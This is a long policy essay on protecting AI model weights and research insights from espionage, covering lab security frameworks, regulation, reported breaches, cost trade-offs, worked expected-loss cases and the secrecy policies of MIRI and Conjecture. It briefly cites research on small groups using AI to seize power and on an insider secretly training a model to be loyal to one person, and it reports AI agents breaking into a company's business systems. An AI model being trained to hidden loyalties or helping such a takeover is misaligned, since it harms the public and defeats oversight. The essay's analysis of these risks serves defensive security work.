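Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set out its own five security levels, numbered 0 to 4. As Aschenbrenner read it, the company placed itself at level 0, and would have needed level 3 to stop a country such as North Korea and level 4 to have a chance against a priority effort by the most capable states. He thought Google probably had the best security of any AI developer and credited it for being candid.

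In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced these levels with RAND's. It recommended SL2 for models that give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. A September 2025 update added a category for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

Google DeepMind recommends these levels for the industry as a whole, and warns that whether it adopts them may depend on whether other developers do. Its reasoning resembles Anthropic's. If three companies have equally dangerous models and one has weak security, a spy can target that one, and the other two companies' spending on security protects the public much less.

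The first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for tighter security around high-risk models and suggested restricting access to algorithmic secrets as well as weights. The April 2025 version requires security controls such as layered defences, restricted access and independent audits for models with what OpenAI calls High capability, but it does not tie these controls to a RAND level or list the attackers they should stop. If a model reached Critical capability, the highest category, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified sufficient safeguards and security controls.

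A reader can therefore tell which attackers Anthropic leaves out, and can infer from RAND's definitions what Google DeepMind recommends. OpenAI's framework does not specify which attackers the company's security should withstand. OpenAI may have better security than the other two, but outsiders have no standard by which to judge a failure.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the buildings and machines that run them. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Each signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers it expects.

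A company that expects a state to attack it should therefore include that state among the threats it defends against, but the code leaves the company to judge whether to expect such an attack. It is also unclear whether covering only unsophisticated insiders, as ASL-3 does, would satisfy the code's requirement about insiders.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they use cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company could comply by describing security that would stop a criminal gang but no one stronger. Developers must report certain serious incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign agency quietly copied an unreleased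 model and used it for research, that provision would not require the developer to report it.

New York also requires safety frameworks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The document proposes also requiring developers to publish regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators, and it names well-resourced states among the likely attackers of model weights.

The Biden administration came close to setting security conditions for weights in January 2025, when it issued export rules that covered the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind them. Under its AI Action Plan of July 2025, government agencies are to work with leading developers to protect their inventions from hackers and insiders. A defence law passed that December directs the Pentagon to draw up security requirements for AI developers that supply it.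 None of these measures sets a standard that every leading developer must meet.

### Four breaches that did not reach the weights

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details of the company's technology from their messages. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. Executives told the staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The *New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024.

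Aschenbrenner, who still worked at OpenAI, then wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him, and he and the company disagree about why. If the executives were right about the hacker, the case is still worrying, because someone without a state's resources obtained research discussions.

In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection system and obtained a digital key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks they had access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not generally released. According to rud.is, Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could query the model but did not get its weights.

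That October a security start-up called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. It said they had reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet reported that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or customers' conversations with its models. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards for security research.

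The two sides disagree more about conduct and severity than about whether the agents got in. The intrusion is poor evidence of how well Anthropic protects its model weights, which are behind other controls. But business systems would be useful to a spy even without the weights. Salary records and internal messages could help a spy looking for recruits work out which employees have access to what, and which are unhappy.

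Also in October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng. The accusation does not imply spying for a government, since a competitor or an aggrieved employee might want to hear the same conversations.

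In each case the company could say that its weights were safe. That is reassuring about the weights, which the frameworks mostly cover, but less so about insights, which people discuss in forums, messages and meetings. A hidden microphone, if there was one, would have been well placed to pick up insights without any access to the weights.

### Could a company reach SL5 and stay in business?

The most common objection to a full lockdown is that no company could afford it. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. A company that spent this much while its competitors did not would fall behind, and its investors would have little reason to allow it. He thought commercial incentives might lead companies to reach SL3 and perhaps some to reach SL4, but no further.

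Some sceptics argue that nobody, however much they spend, can keep a file in constant use away from a leading state's top-priority operation for two years. A company that tried would have to trust or replace its chips, its network equipment and millions of lines of software written by strangers. A security expert whom Aschenbrenner consulted thought China could probably steal the weights even after an all-out private effort to protect them, if that were its first priority. The expert believed that only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 per cent.

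Government involvement does not guarantee security either. Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including the forms on which people seeking security clearances disclose their debts and relationships. The CIA kept its staff records in a separate database. According to Ladish, China could then identify CIA officers posing as diplomats because their names were missing from the stolen files, and the United States had to withdraw some of the officers.

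Supporters of stronger security reply that it can help even if it falls short of SL5. A state that uses an unknown software flaw risks revealing it, and a replacement can cost millions of dollars, so each added defence makes the state choose its targets more carefully. Aschenbrenner also argued that companies only had to stay ahead of China's actual effort, which he thought was still well below its maximum in 2024. That argument supports raising security steadily, but it depends on noticing in time when China increases its effort.

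He also answered the complaint that security slows research. If every American company accepted the same 10 per cent slowdown, he argued, none would fall behind the others, and the country would be better off with 90 per cent of its progress protected than with all of it stolen.

Security measures that slow American research by 10 per cent can slow the growth of the American lead by much more, because that growth is the difference between two rates of progress. Suppose that American laboratories make 12 months of progress a year and Chinese ones would make nine without stealing. The American lead then grows by three months a year. A 10 per cent slowdown cuts American progress to 10.8 months and the growth of the lead to 1.8 months, a loss of 40 per cent. Protecting the next generation of training methods might well be worth that loss, but protecting a small saving in computing costs probably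 would not.

### Secrecy and the people at the top

Strict secrecy also gives power to the few people who have access. If only a few dozen employees know what a company's best model can do, the company's leaders could use it for their own ends, and colleagues, regulators and journalists would find it hard to notice. This kind of exclusive access is one of the main concerns in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group might use AI to seize power. The report also calls for strong security inside AI companies, because an insider could secretly train a model to be loyal to one person.

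Security already limits what outsiders can check. Anthropic published its ten controls in August but blacked out its caveats about six of them and did not say which six. A spy would want that information, but a customer or legislator also needs it to judge the company's security.

The usual reply is that a company can keep its methods secret while being open about what its models can do, how it tests them and what has gone wrong. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, companies have internal controls strict enough to bind their chief executives. It already shares its full risk reports with its regular staff. When outside reviewers examine a report, it promises to remove only what the law requires or what it must withhold to keep its legal rights. On 15 December 2026, it is due to publish a proposal for how governments could support independent evaluators who work inside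 AI companies.

These arrangements depend heavily on the company's goodwill. Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, although since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold it to its mission, has had to approve them. A voluntary arrangement is also easiest to abandon in the kind of emergency where outside scrutiny would be most valuable.

### Rivals who can see each other

Another objection is that security good enough to keep out every spy could make the American and Chinese governments more nervous. If China can't see into American laboratories, it may assume the worst and prepare to sabotage them, or rush its own projects. The United States would have the same reasons to fear a Chinese laboratory it couldn't see into. The deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe depends on each side knowing roughly how far the other has got, and they expect espionage to provide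 some of that knowledge.

Arms control offers one possible way round this. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of verification, and not to deliberately hide their defences from them. Both continued to guard their weapon designs. Governments could similarly let inspectors confirm the size of a training run or the results of certain tests without showing them the model's weights or training recipe.

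Aschenbrenner would object that leaked secrets make the race more dangerous. A country that is one or two years ahead can take six months to make a model safe and keep its lead, but not if leaks have cut that lead to one or two months. This objection is strongest against sharing weights and insights. It is weaker against letting a rival see how large a project is or what it can do, although that may also prompt the rival to speed up.

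Anthropic suggests in its recommendations that developers bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. No such regime covers American and Chinese laboratories today. In the meantime, spying is a poor substitute for inspection, because an agency that has broken in to see what a model can do can also copy it or tamper with it.

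## When to raise and when to relax security: four worked cases

A company such as Anthropic can assume that states are interested in it. Most research groups have to guess how likely an agency is to notice them, and a single striking result can make that guess out of date. The expected-loss formula multiplies the chance of attention by the chance of theft and by the harm a theft would do, then adds the cost of the defences. It helps a group work out which of its guesses matter, though the group still has to make them.

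The table gives inputs for four cases, all invented for illustration. The entries under each security level give the chance that an interested agency would succeed within a year, followed by the yearly cost of the defences. The levels are ISLs for the first three cases and WSLs for the last. A dash means the defences would cost more than the theft.

| Case | Chance of attention in a year | Harm if stolen | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
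|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown theorist | 1.1% | $300,000 | 30%, $500 | 10%, $50,000 | – | – |
| University group | 30% | $3 million | 70%, $50,000 | 25%, $500,000 | – | – |
| Small laboratory | 10% | $100 million | 80%, $200,000 | 50%, $2 million | 20%, $15 million | 10%, $60 million |
| Leading developer's weights | 90% | $10 billion | 95%, $50 million | 90%, $200 million | 50%, $1 billion | 20%, $5 billion |

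The same level of security stops fewer thefts from the laboratory than from the theorist, because an agency would send more and better people after a more valuable target.

### A theorist with early ideas

The theorist works at a large university and has never demonstrated anything. The 1.1 per cent is the sum of the earlier guesses of 0.1 per cent for an unknown person and 1 per cent for the university's email. The theorist thinks the ideas have a 2 per cent chance of working. If they work, a thief's use of them would do $10 million of harm, and there is a 10 per cent chance that they would spread and do another $50 million. The expected harm is therefore $15 million if the ideas work, and $300,000 after allowing for the 2 per cent chance that they do.

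If the theorist reuses a password and leaves the laptop unencrypted, 90 per cent of interested agencies would get the notes, for an expected loss of about $3,000 a year. For $500, the theorist can encrypt the laptop, require a second proof of identity at login and keep the ideas out of university email. This reduces the total cost, counting both expected losses and security spending, to about $1,500. ISL3 would raise the total to more than $50,000, nearly all of it for security, so the theorist should stop at ISL2.

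A successful test would change this the most. If a small experiment showed that the ideas worked, the harm from a theft would rise from $300,000 to $15 million. The total cost would then be $50,000 at ISL2 and $66,500 at ISL3. ISL2 would still be cheaper, but only while nobody knew about the result. Doubling the chance of attention would be enough to make ISL3 the better choice.

### A university group that people have heard of

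The group has ten members and either a famous leader or a defence grant, so it is much more likely to attract an intelligence agency. The total is $680,000 a year at ISL2 and $725,000 at ISL3. Because the inputs are guesses, this difference is too small to justify choosing one level over the other.

The group can choose between ISL2 and ISL3 by asking how much of its work it will publish anyway. Stealing a paper that will appear in six months gains a thief only six months. If most of the group's work were like this, the harm from a theft might be $1 million, and ISL2 would cost less than half as much as ISL3. If the group also had a defence project that it would never publish, and stealing it would do $10 million of harm, the total cost for that project would be $2.15 million at ISL2 and $1.25 million at ISL3. The group would do best to put the defence project behind ISL3 and leave everything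 else at ISL2.

### A small laboratory with a cheaper way to train

The laboratory has 30 employees and an unpublished method that cuts the cost of training a model by two-thirds. Few outsiders have heard of it. The total cost is $8.2 million at ISL2, $7 million at ISL3 and $17 million at ISL4, so ISL3 is the cheapest.

The laboratory now plans to announce a model that it trained for a third of the usual price. The announcement won't reveal the method, but every engineer who reads it will know that a method exists. To decide whether it needs ISL4, the laboratory can work out how high the chance of attention, p, would have to be:

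- At ISL3 the total is p × 0.5 × $100 million + $2 million, or $50 million × p + $2 million.
- At ISL4 it is p × 0.2 × $100 million + $15 million, or $20 million × p + $15 million.
- The two are equal when $30 million × p = $13 million, so p is about 0.43.

The laboratory should stay at ISL3 unless the chance of attention is above 43 per cent, at which point ISL4 is worth the money. If the announcement raised the chance from 10 to 60 per cent, the total would be $32 million at ISL3 and $27 million at ISL4.

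But a company needs years to reach ISL4, and by then somebody else may have found the method. The laboratory could get a similar benefit sooner by letting fewer people see the method. If restricting it to five employees lowered the chance of theft at ISL3 from 50 to 35 per cent at little cost, the total after the announcement would be $23 million, which is less than the total at ISL4.

### A leading developer's weights

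For the leading developer, the total is $8.3 billion at WSL3, $5.5 billion at WSL4 and $6.8 billion at WSL5. WSL5 itself costs $5 billion, a third of a hypothetical $15 billion budget, in line with Ladish's guess. WSL4 would still be the cheapest if the chance of attention were 70 per cent instead of 90, so this company, unlike the small laboratory, gains little from a better estimate of how interested spies are.

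The choice depends more on whose losses the company counts. The $10 billion covers only the company's own losses. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that the thief would use the model to cause, or fail to prevent, a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected loss from a theft rises by another $10 billion. WSL5 then becomes the better choice, at $8.6 billion against $10 billion for WSL4. A government that counted everybody's losses would therefore want WSL5, even though a company that answers only to its shareholders would stop at WSL4.

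### Old notes and new fame

These calculations cover a single year, but notes can last for decades. Suppose a theorist has a 0.1 per cent chance of attracting an agency's interest in each of nine years, then becomes famous, which raises the chance to 50 per cent in the tenth. Notes written in the first year and kept for the whole decade face about a 50 per cent chance that an agency takes an interest while they exist, and less than one percentage point of that comes from the first nine years.

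This is why Wentworth wants a theorist who relies on obscurity to stay uninteresting. A theorist who later does something that would impress outsiders may have to keep it secret to avoid drawing readers to the earlier work. He thinks this will seldom be much of a burden, because most old theory doesn't end up mattering for making AI more capable. Staying uninteresting only hurts a theorist whose early work was unusually important, and that theorist is also the most likely to become famous.

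A theorist can't fully control how much attention they attract. A former co-author may become well known, or a neglected subject may become fashionable. One commenter on Wentworth's essay thought government spying on theorists unlikely, but made an exception for a group that built a prototype of a safe AGI on unusual principles. An adversary with AI tools might then find it worthwhile to go through everything the group had posted.

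An agency can do the same with files it has already stolen. If it copied a university's email in 2023, it can easily search the archive again in 2028 for the name of a theorist who didn't interest it at the time of the theft. Any security the theorist adds in 2028 can't protect that copy.

An intelligence agency can keep encrypted files until it has computers that can break the encryption. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers and for copies of data that expire. They introduce secure deletion at ISL3. A theorist with no budget can at least delete unneeded old drafts so that later intruders can't copy them.

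### When most of the parts are already public

Another commenter thought Wentworth's advice would fail just when it mattered. A theorist who follows it publishes nearly everything, because any one result is probably useless. Then the theorist combines years of published work with a new insight, sees that the combination would make AI much more powerful, and keeps it secret. By then, 95 per cent of the necessary ideas are in print, and another researcher might work out the rest and post it without considering the risk. Spies would also start to take an interest around then, since the theorist's work has turned out to be important.

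Wentworth replied that publishing the 95 per cent would cut only about 10 per cent off the average time before a stranger built the thing. He compared it to a library of code written for other programmers. Nobody uses a library that is 95 per cent complete, and a programmer who needs what it does will probably start from scratch. Few people use even a complete library unless it comes with a demonstration.

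The analogy is good for ordinary readers, who don't know that the library exists. It is weaker for an agency that knows what the theorist achieved and is looking for the missing piece. A small percentage can also be a long time. If a stranger would have needed ten years, 10 per cent is a year, longer than most of the leads AI companies are trying to protect.

Wentworth conceded part of the objection. If his work is useful for alignment, it is also more likely to be useful for making AI powerful, so he expects to regret publishing in exactly the cases where he might otherwise have succeeded. The commenter had no remedy. The obvious one is to keep everything private from the start, which one research group tried.

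### MIRI's years of secrecy

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. MIRI's *2018 Update*, by its executive director, Nate Soares, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Soares mainly wanted to avoid releasing alignment insights that also make AI more capable, which was Wentworth's worry too, rather than to defend against spies. He thought it might be years before anyone could predict which insights would have that effect.

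He also expected secrecy to speed up the work. Researchers had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. At MIRI's closed retreats, researchers reported thinking more freely because they could have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. But MIRI also expected secrecy to make it much harder to recruit, collaborate, raise money and get outside criticism.

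Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the experiment was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. MIRI still kept most of its other work secret by default, but it had published some, including a new mathematical framework for describing agents.

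The result does not show that secrecy caused the failure, since most attempts at new foundations for AI would probably fail even if done openly. Clark's data also proved hard to collect. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried in some areas of research, or why that didn't work. Other researchers may therefore repeat MIRI's mistakes.

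There is better evidence about how secrecy affected the staff. Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, on a small team that Soares loosely mentored, and described it in an online dialogue, *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Ideas that came from Soares could not leave the team without his approval. But the purpose of the project was to absorb his way of thinking, so the researchers struggled to tell which of their own ideas derived from his. Before sharing anything, they had to discuss at length where it had come from, which discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares later said that, under his agreement with the team, one member was to judge what the team could share, and that he had perhaps failed to make this clear to the others.

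When the team finally talked to an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. Kwa concluded that the team had been too cautious. He doubted a breakthrough would have come all at once, so they could have worked in public until their results became impressive, then gone private.

One member of the team later estimated that there was perhaps a 15 per cent chance that their way of thinking could help make AI more capable. If it could, it had a 15 per cent chance of spreading if the team was careful and a 50 per cent chance if they talked to lots of people without publishing. The overall risk was therefore about 2 per cent with care and 7.5 per cent without, so caution reduced it by between five and six percentage points. Whether that was worth a year with little outside criticism depends on how much harm the ideas could have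 done. The same person had earlier put the chance that the ideas were useful at 45 per cent, which would make the benefit of caution three times as large.

Kwa's proposal to work in public first is less burdensome than MIRI's policy, but the objection about the 95 per cent applies to it. It also requires a group to notice its own breakthrough promptly and start keeping secrets without alerting anyone. A group can make that easier by choosing smaller things to keep secret.

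### Keeping one idea offline

Conjecture, an AI alignment company, published an internal policy that classifies each project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while members of named groups, such as another research organisation, may know about a private one. If someone on a public project has an idea that might make AI more capable, the company can start a separate secret project to investigate it. The public project continues, so people who follow it don't see it suddenly go quiet.

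The policy keeps the list of people who know each secret short because every added person makes a leak more likely. If each employee has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 21 per cent. With five people it would be 77 per cent. By default, staff share secret and private information by word of mouth, which leaves fewer files to steal. Conjecture designed the policy to prevent accidental leaks and left resistance to spies for later policies. The list itself is a small security risk, since a spy who found it would know whom to approach.

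A theorist can go further and keep one idea on a computer that never connects to a network. The theorist whose small test succeeded faced a total of $50,000 at ISL2. Suppose a separate laptop costs $2,000 a year, including a backup in a safe, and lowers an interested agency's chance of success to 5 per cent. The expected theft loss is then 0.011 × 0.05 × $15 million, or about $8,000, which makes the total about $10,000, a fifth of the total at ISL2. The theorist can still discuss everything else by email.

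This works only while the idea is small. The theorist can't use commercial AI models to develop it, and a colleague who hears about it can still repeat it. The small laboratory couldn't keep its method on a laptop, because a method for training large models has to run on large computers. It could use "information tenting", as OpenAI did while developing its o1 model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the Financial Times, reports that only staff with access to the project could discuss it with the people working on it. OpenAI also keeps internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves a connection.

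Tenting has some of the drawbacks of full compartments. It has frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. But a laboratory can tent one project in weeks and lift the restrictions when the secret no longer matters.

### Tightening before the news gets out

A group should raise its security before it does something that will make it more visible. The clearest case is a public demonstration. The small laboratory becomes much more likely to attract attention on the day of the announcement, and spies who break in that week will find whatever is still on its systems. Before the announcement, it should therefore close unused accounts, let fewer people access the method and delete stray copies.

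Hiring a well-known researcher has a similar effect, because an agency may already be following that person's correspondence. A large grant can also have this effect, because funders often announce what they are paying for and outsiders learn that the funder has examined the work and thinks it promising. The group usually knows about the hire or grant weeks in advance and can tighten its security before the announcement.

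A test that reveals a large gain is harder to plan for, because nobody knows the result beforehand. When researchers first see the result, it may already be in a shared log and a dozen chat messages. In a debate about MIRI's secrecy, one commenter suggested that by the time a group knows it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late or too risky to create a policy. A group can agree before the experiment that if training costs fall by more than, say, 20 per cent, the results go only to a named person. Conjecture has a stricter policy, under which any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable starts out secret.

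Preparing too early can do damage as well. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, by a researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, describes how management told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Critics objected that researchers work badly when they can't talk to each other, while defenders replied that armies and intelligence agencies routinely share secrets only with people who need them. An agreement that takes effect only when a result crosses a threshold avoids most of this damage.

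Many organisations act only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI sped up its security changes after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). By then OpenAI's secrets about o1 had lost some of their value, because DeepSeek had published its own method.

### When a secret stops being worth keeping

Groups find it easier to add restrictions than to remove them, because nobody is blamed for keeping a secret too long. But restrictions take money and time every year, while the harm they prevent can disappear suddenly. If a competitor published a method as good as the small laboratory's, the harm from a theft might fall from $100 million to $5 million. The total would then be $600,000 at ISL2 and $2.25 million at ISL3, so the laboratory should return to ISL2. Setting a review date for each secret makes it more likely that a group will relax restrictions it no longer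 needs. Conjecture planned to review its policy and access lists every quarter.

The simplest reason to relax security is that the idea didn't work when tested. After a year without impressive results, Kwa was less worried about sharing most of what his team had done. Before relaxing security, the group should ask why the idea failed. If the theory was wrong, publishing the failure saves other people time. But if the group lacked enough computing power, a thief with more of it might succeed using the same notes.

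A group can also relax security when others publish the idea or something better replaces it. But a published idea may be one of hundreds that nobody has shown to work. Conjecture uses a published technique to train networks faster, and it keeps that use secret because revealing it would draw attention to the technique. A laboratory in that position can stop guarding the theory but should be slower to tell people that it works.

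Safety research is a reason to relax security even when the work succeeds. MIRI gave the example of interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates an upper and a lower limit for each answer instead of a single number. This guarantees that the error is no larger than the user thinks, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. If alignment research produced something similar, MIRI would want to distribute it as widely as possible so that the people building powerful AI would adopt it. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. A result of that kind might make AI both safer and more capable, and MIRI was much less sure that it should publish one.

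When rivals ought to adopt a safety method, its theft may do no harm, but keeping it secret does harm for as long as they go without it. Methods for detecting tampering need more care, but a company can still publish how they work and keep secret the particular tests it runs on its own models.
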